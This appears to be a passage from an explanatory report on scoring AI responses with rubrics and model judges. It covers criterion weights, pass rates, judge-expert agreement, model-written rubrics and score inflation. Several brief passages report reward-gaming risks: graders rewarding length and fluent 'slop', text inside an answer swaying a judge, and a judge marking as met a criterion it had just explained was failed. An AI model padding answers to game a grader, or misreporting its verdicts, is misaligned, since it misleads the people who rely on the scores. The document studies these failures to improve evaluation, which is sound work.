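In the equation Aw = λw, A is the table of ratios, w is the list of weights and λ is the largest number for which the equation has a nonzero solution. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model receives its earlier answers and its reasons for them, then compares the pairs again.

Suppose α is 2 and the model ranks the merits of the contract rubric in the same order as the expert did:

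| Criterion | Expert's share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Recommendation | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Notice period | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The memo with only the clause still scores higher than the memo with only the notice period and cost, but the scores are 0.39 and 0.33 instead of 0.50 and 0.25. The estimated weights are closer together because the comparisons record which criterion matters more but not by how much, so a criterion that matters slightly more produces the same ratio as one that matters ten times as much.

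Yang and colleagues report that their weights outperformed equal weights and several other methods at identifying the preferred of two answers on six benchmarks. This is evidence that weights can matter when comparing two answers, but overlapping criteria can still credit a response several times for the same point. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of criteria. For a single task, four criteria need 12 questions to the model and 150 need 22,350, before any repeats.

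### Why official weights can lose to equal ones

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that even the right weights may not help an imperfect judge. They used PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each response really meets and officially weights hard criteria 3 and soft ones 1. Two models judged the responses, and five methods converted their judgments into scores. For each of the ten combinations, the researchers counted how often the scores put a whole group of responses in the correct order.

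The official weights did better than equal weights in four combinations, equally well in two and worse in four. This is surprising because the correct order was based on the official weights, so with perfect verdicts those weights would have reproduced it every time.

Fan and colleagues explain the result by how sharply a judge separates good responses from bad ones on each criterion. Their judges gave a number that expressed confidence, and the reward gain of a criterion is

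gain = average score when the criterion is met − average score when it is not

A criterion's real influence on the ranking is its weight times its gain, which is the difference between the average scores a judge gives right and wrong answers. Suppose the notice period has a weight of 3, and a judge's scores for it average 0.9 when the memo is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. The recommendation has a weight of 5, but its scores average 0.6 and 0.3. The notice period then has an influence of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the recommendation has 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the notice period affects the ranking more despite its smaller weight.

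With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, rescaling every criterion to the same gain lowered the share of groups in the right order from 75.30% to 70.26% on the dataset's training portion. When a judge can barely tell good recommendations from bad ones, stretching its scores also enlarges their random errors. A small gain can therefore help by limiting the influence of a criterion that the judge applies badly.

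The evidence against official weights is weaker for benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts. When Fan and colleagues reduced the judges' scores to yes or no, both judges did better with the official weights, by 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points, perhaps partly because unequal weights break ties. The official weights' four losses were all below one point. Judging by the smallest step in the results, each loss amounts to between two and five groups out of about 520.

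Fan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. Its weights beat equal ones in nine of the ten combinations and lost by 0.19 points in the other. However, the network needs responses whose correct order is already known. Its weights also partly correct for the judge's weaknesses, so readers can't treat them as measures of importance, and a new judge may need new ones.

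### Nearly right entries in Crypto Accounting Bench

The cost of compensation is easiest to see when a response is useful only if all of it is right. Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026), in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, give models the details of a cryptocurrency transaction and a company's full list of accounts. The model has to reconstruct the accounting entry that the company posted. For 76 of the 118 tasks, the score has these weights:

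| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accounting treatment | 25% |
| Main account | 25% |
| Second account | 15% |
| Debit and credit sides | 15% |
| Amounts | 15% |
| Complete entry | 5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score, 77.43%. Kimi K3 had the highest pass rate, 56.78% (67 tasks). A task counts as passed only if at least one of three attempts meets every criterion and clears seven gates. Because the pass rate allows three attempts and comes from a different model, the gap between the two figures understates how often a nearly correct entry is still wrong.

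In the published counts, the 12 models averaged 75.5% across 4,248 attempts, but only 43.0% of attempts passed. Attempts that failed at least one criterion still averaged about 55%. An entry posted to the wrong main account can score 55%, even though an accountant would have to correct it. The mistake may also fail the criteria for debit and credit sides and for completeness, lowering the score by 45 percentage points in total.

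Khattab and colleagues also tested the scoring with deliberately wrong entries. They replaced every amount with 999.99, which kept debits and credits equal. These entries still scored 0.85 or 0.90 on 113 of the tasks. A gate for material errors caught them.

But gates can reject good work too. Of 1,917 attempts with a perfect rubric score, 92 failed a gate. Some may have been correct accounting in a different form, such as two postings combined into one with the same net amount, or an account name that the company's entry didn't use. These gates compare an entry with the form of a stored answer, so they share the main weakness of exact match. A gate is safer if it tests for something that no acceptable response could contain.

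### What a pass rate leaves out

Pass rates also lose information that partial credit keeps. In the consulting benchmark, a response is acceptable only if it has no zero grade, averages at least 2.5 out of 3 and passes at least 80% of the checks. The three agents had 11, 9 and 9 acceptable responses out of 70, too few to tell them apart. Their average scores were 61.4 for o3, 52.6 for Gemini and 38.5 for Claude, and the gap between o3 and Claude was far larger than chance would explain. Part of that gap comes from the rule that one zero grade cancels a response's whole score, not from partial credit.

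BankerToolBench has an even stricter test, which requires a model to meet every critical criterion. The bankers reviewed each of these criteria to confirm that a client could not accept work that failed it. GPT-5.4 met them all on 2% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on none and the other seven models on 1%. GPT-5.4's average score of 58% might wrongly suggest that it had finished more than half of the tasks. The pass rates do not help rank the models, but they are important to a bank considering whether to delegate the work.

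A weighted score can still help predict how much editing a single deliverable needs. In 172 evaluations, bankers rated how close a deliverable was to something they would send to their boss. Deliverables that scored at least 80% were 3.35 times as likely to need only light edits or none. One banker's approval predicted another's about equally well, with a ratio of 3.68. But Lau and colleagues chose the 80% cutoff because it gave the highest ratio in the same data, so the ratio will probably be lower on new deliverables. None of the deliverables was ready to send without changes.

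### The Polish examination

The clearest legal example of a high rubric score hiding a failure comes from Poland. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B in the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, human candidates have 120 minutes to decide a case and can score up to 100 points. The official committee and a model judge both graded the models' judgments.

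According to Nagl, the judge had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points. The committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors, any one of which is enough to fail a script. Karp and colleagues write that the aim in law is "always correct" rather than "correct on average".

The case includes only three judgments and uses models that are now old, so it can't show how often this happens. The judge may have noticed the errors and deducted only a few points, in which case better weights or a gate would have helped. It may also have missed the errors, in which case no formula could have corrected the score.

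Nagl recommends that examiners define cardinal errors in advance and either attach minus points to them or lower the grade below the calculated one. Nobody has tested whether this would have changed the result in Poland, where turning 90 points into 37 would take a deduction of 53. Examiners also disagree about which errors deserve a penalty, so deciding which ones to treat as gates needs at least as much review as choosing the weights.

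### Many answers or one

Weights can affect a single answer's score a lot but a ranking of models only a little, because their effects partly cancel out over many tasks. Suppose new weights change the score difference between two models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points on each task. Over 100 independent tasks, the standard deviation of the change in the average difference is 5/√100 = 0.5 points. That could easily swap two models that are 0.4 points apart, as in BankerToolBench, but not two that are several points apart. For someone who relies on one memo, the standard deviation is still 5 points.

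Averaging scores across tasks doesn't remove a fault that one model repeats on many of them. Claude Opus 4.6 often typed key values into its spreadsheets instead of using formulas, which bankers consider unacceptable because the results don't update when someone changes an assumption. The more weight a rubric gives to working formulas, the lower such a model scores. In BankerToolBench, tripling the weight of a whole category moved Claude Opus 4.6 by at most one place, but a repeated fault could decide the order of models whose scores are close.

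A builder who only wants to rank models therefore gains little from refining the weights if the rubric is long and its criteria tend to agree. If people will use the score to decide whether a particular response is acceptable, the builder also has to specify which failures make a response unacceptable regardless of its other merits. The builder can compute both a weighted score and a pass rate from the same verdicts, so reporting both takes almost no extra work.

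The weights alone are not enough to identify which failures belong on that list. In the contract rubric, a response loses only 6 points for advising a breach but earns 10 for finding the clause.

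## How far criterion verdicts can be trusted

A gate against advising a breach works only if the judge detects the bad advice. Researchers test a judge's accuracy by having people and the judge apply the same criteria to the same responses and measuring how well their verdicts agree.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose a lawyer and a model judge each give 100 verdicts on memos about the supply contract:

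| | Lawyer: met | Lawyer: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 70 | 10 |
| Judge: not met | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 verdicts, but a judge that marked everything as met would also agree with the lawyer on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both mark criteria as met 80% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of verdicts. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and is 0 for the judge that marks everything as met.

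Macro F1 measures agreement for each kind of verdict separately and then takes the average:

F1 for a verdict = 2 × times both gave it / (times the judge gave it + times the lawyer gave it)

F1 is 140/160 = 0.875 for "met" and 20/40 = 0.50 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69. The judge is much worse at recognising unmet criteria than met ones, which the overall 80% does not show.

If experts disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose two lawyers agree on a share q of their verdicts. A judge can match both lawyers on those verdicts but only one of them on the rest:

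highest average agreement with the two lawyers = q + (1 − q)/2

If two lawyers agree on 80% of verdicts (q = 0.80), a judge's average agreement with them can be at most 90%. A judge that agrees with each lawyer 80% of the time is 10 points below that ceiling, even though it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. It contradicts both lawyers on 10 of every 100 verdicts.

### Agreement on PRBench and ResearchRubrics

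For *PRBench*, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three model judges grade responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks:

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| the other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. If about half the criteria were met, a kappa of 0.6 would mean 80% raw agreement. The judges would then have contradicted both experts on roughly one verdict in ten, as in the example above.

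The experts' own kappa is low given how readily independent experts had endorsed the benchmark's criteria. Experts can evidently accept a criterion as fair and still disagree about whether a response meets it.

Wrong verdicts do less damage to a ranking if the judge makes them equally often for every model. Suppose it misses a share a of the met criteria and wrongly credits a share b of the unmet ones. If a response really meets a share s of equally weighted criteria, then

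expected score = (1 − a)s + b(1 − s)

If a grader wrongly fails 10% of the criteria an answer meets and wrongly passes 20% of those it doesn't, true scores of 0.40 and 0.60 become 0.48 and 0.62. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. If the error rates differ between the models being graded, the order can change too.

For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues compared three model judges with nine human graders on 303 reports. Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with met or not-met verdicts, but fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 with a third level, "partially satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart.

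The drop justifies caution about partial credit, but macro F1 exaggerates the problem. Random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three, so some drop is inevitable. Macro F1 also treats every confusion alike, although confusing neighbouring levels changes the score by only half the criterion's points. Suppose a lawyer considers the 5-point recommendation partially satisfied and the judge considers it satisfied. The score is off by 2.5 points with three levels, but by 5 in the two-level version, which counted partial work as not met.

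The three research agents ranked in the same order with and without partial credit, although partial credit raised their scores by 6 to 8 percentage points. A builder who wants to give partial credit should define what earns the middle level and compare both the judge's points and its verdicts with an expert's.

Finer scales have had mixed results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. Ratings lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B in all four settings but raised that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three. The paper measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not against human grades.

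### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

When a judge grades the whole rubric at once, its assessment of one criterion may influence its other verdicts. Psychologists call this the halo effect in people. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids this but takes more compute, because the judge has to process the response again each time.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared separate calls with whole-rubric calls in September 2026. They gave three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human judgments. They also tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. The language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in four of 27 comparisons with separate calls and three with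 whole-rubric calls, so the method made little difference to this result. The published cost ratios imply that whole-rubric calls were about 45% cheaper for the OpenAI and Google models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues found a larger effect. Judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first half of the rubric, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites another study, on essay scoring and instruction following, in which judges also tended to agree more with people when they assessed criteria in separate calls.

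These results are compatible if weak judges lose track of a long list and stronger ones mostly don't. Separate calls are the safer choice for a small judge. For a stronger one, a builder could test both methods on a human-graded sample and use the cheaper one if the results are similar. The first study is weaker evidence for long work, since its longest item with graded levels had only 1,114 words.

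### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Rao and Callison-Burch used nine sets of responses, seven of which had criteria with several levels. On six of those seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower levels on average than the human raters. The difference was largest for essays by learners of English. In the human labels, 36.3% of verdicts were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% for any setup of these four judges. Part of that gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

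Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the criteria, such as how many small mistakes a good essay may contain. They formed this explanation after seeing the errors and haven't tested it. The explanation also doesn't fit every judge. The Decider, a classifier-like model from Perplexity, matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as individual raters matched the average of the others (51.4%).

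A judge that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, but it makes a fixed pass mark harder to reach. Judges differ in leniency, as those in *GIM* did, so scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

The judges also made the same mistakes. On all seven sets with graded levels, they agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

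Clarifying a rubric's criteria can make judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes an October 2026 test in which five judges applied rubrics from three benchmarks, and an editing model rewrote the parts on which they disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for more than two graders. Their correlation with expert ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within chance. On the other two benchmarks, neither agreement among the judges nor correlation with experts changed clearly.

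For example, the criterion "Names a cost of the chosen course" in the contract rubric doesn't specify whether an implied cost is enough. If the editor adds that the memo must state the cost explicitly, the judges will agree more often. But if most lawyers would accept an implied cost, the judges will be agreeing on the wrong reading. Disagreement among judges can show that a criterion is unclear, but someone who knows what the experts meant has to decide how to fix it.

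### Rubrics written by models

Because expert rubrics are expensive, many builders would like a model to write them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. They selected pairs likely to mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the responses. The table gives the share of pairs in which four of the seven judges tested chose the same response as people:

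| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge itself | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics helped the judges far more than the judges' own rubrics, which helped a little. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, and newer models may write better criteria. More computation didn't close the gap. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of four lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%.

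One task asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates a total.

Five methods for writing rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. *RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since Samaya's experts also wrote very different lists for the same question. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the human criteria were more useful.

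Even with human rubrics, the judges chose wrongly in at least 15% of pairs. Some of these errors came from misapplying the rubric. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required but still preferred it for its better explanation.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. This finding comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a paper by researchers at Meta. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding:

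| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| refined in several rounds | 73.3% | 64.8% |

The rubrics written from the question alone did worse than guessing. Ties may explain part of this, because a response wins only if its total is strictly higher. Generic criteria may also reward a clear explanation of a wrong answer. Refinement split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses met, and dropped criteria that overlapped or that favoured a weaker model's responses. The last filter assumes, like *LexRubric*'s test, that the stronger model's work is better.

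*C2* found a milder form of the same danger. Most model-written rubrics barely changed a judge's confidence in the right answer, but on a hard set of pairs, the low-quality ones made the judge less accurate than it was without a rubric.

Letting a model expand an expert's criteria can also reduce agreement with human graders. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifiers and examples to their criteria, macro F1 with human graders fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model was told to rewrite criteria without adding anything new, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01. The drop is therefore more likely to come from added requirements than from rewording.

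The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which tested judges on reports about planted weaknesses, different sets of checks passed from about 4% to about 96% of the correct reports. Changing the judge usually moved the pass rate by only a few points. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that six judges moved away from their earlier consensus when grading without a scoring key, and that more reasoning helped them more without the key than with it. That consensus came from models, so it doesn't show that the original grades were right.

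Nagl concludes that model-written legal rubrics have fallen short of expert-written ones in comparisons so far. The models in those comparisons had no reference solution to work from. It is not yet known whether expert review could close the gap at an acceptable cost.

### Inflated scores

A response can raise its rubric score by including more material. A memo that lists ten possible costs of negotiating will probably include a real one and earn the 2 points, even if the other nine are irrelevant. Irrelevant items don't lower the score unless another criterion penalises padding.

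Sharma and colleagues found correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three research agents. Longer reports may contain more of what the rubric asks for, or judges may grade them more leniently. Separating the two explanations would take reports that differ in length but not in content. On *PRBench*, though, three models wrote responses nearly twice as long as the best ones and scored lower. In *JudgmentBench*, judges' preference for length accounted for much of the advantage of comparisons. Separate criteria should limit this preference, but nobody has shown that they remove it.

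Text inside an answer can also sway a judge.

Polish can mislead judges even when length is nearly equal. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports results from a research blog post that Meta published in September 2026. Meta's researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement within about 15% of the original's length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and judge. The judges preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. With grading criteria that GPT-5.6 had written for each task, the model's section scored higher every time.

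According to Novaknown, Meta found that these rubrics rewarded breadth and fluent prose, and penalised experts for leaving things out on purpose. An expert may omit a topic from an introduction because it belongs later in the paper, and lose marks under a checklist that includes it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that training a model against such a grader will only encourage more "slop", its word for the poor writing that these graders score highly.

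The experiment assumes that the expert's section is better. That is plausible for published papers, but the 38 human judgments Novaknown counts don't test it, because they compare a trained model with its untrained version. Meta's remedy relies on the same assumption. Meta revises the instructions for writing rubrics until expert passages score higher than a model's, then trains the model against the new rubrics and repeats the process. In a small trial, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the model's favour to 2.76 points in the experts' favour. Rubrics selected this way could also reward signs of human authorship unrelated to quality.

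### Ways to make verdicts more reliable

The simplest precaution is to use a fixed version of the judge. Companies can update a model without changing its name, which can change a benchmark score even when the responses stay the same. Even a fixed version can give different verdicts on the same response. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice, 71 of 82 verdicts matched. Builders should also store the responses so that they can regrade them all when a company retires the judge.

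Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly more accurate than its best single judge. Several judges are still useful for measuring differences in leniency and finding unclear criteria, but a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

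A builder can also require the judge to quote the passage that supports each verdict. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the response, and a person can check the verdict without rereading a long memo. This works less well for omissions, because the judge has nothing to quote when its verdict is that a memo never mentions written notice.

The available tests concern explanations rather than quotations, and they suggest that asking a judge for reasons doesn't by itself make it accurate. In five of eight settings, Zhang, Li and colleagues got the most accurate verdicts when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. An explanation can also contradict the verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a criterion against asking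 follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met.

The most direct check is to compare a sample of verdicts with human grades. To estimate agreement p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a builder needs about

number of verdicts = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

If agreement is near 80%, the builder needs 246 verdicts to estimate it with a margin of error of five percentage points. The builder needs more if many verdicts come from the same response, since their errors may be related. The sample should include every model under test, because a judge that favours one of them can change the ranking even when its overall agreement is high. At least two experts should grade each response, or the builder can't tell the judge's errors from an expert's.

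Nagl adds that researchers have to test the rubric separately from the judge's use of it. A judge could apply the narrowly worded contract rubric without error and still mark down a good memo that recommends negotiation.
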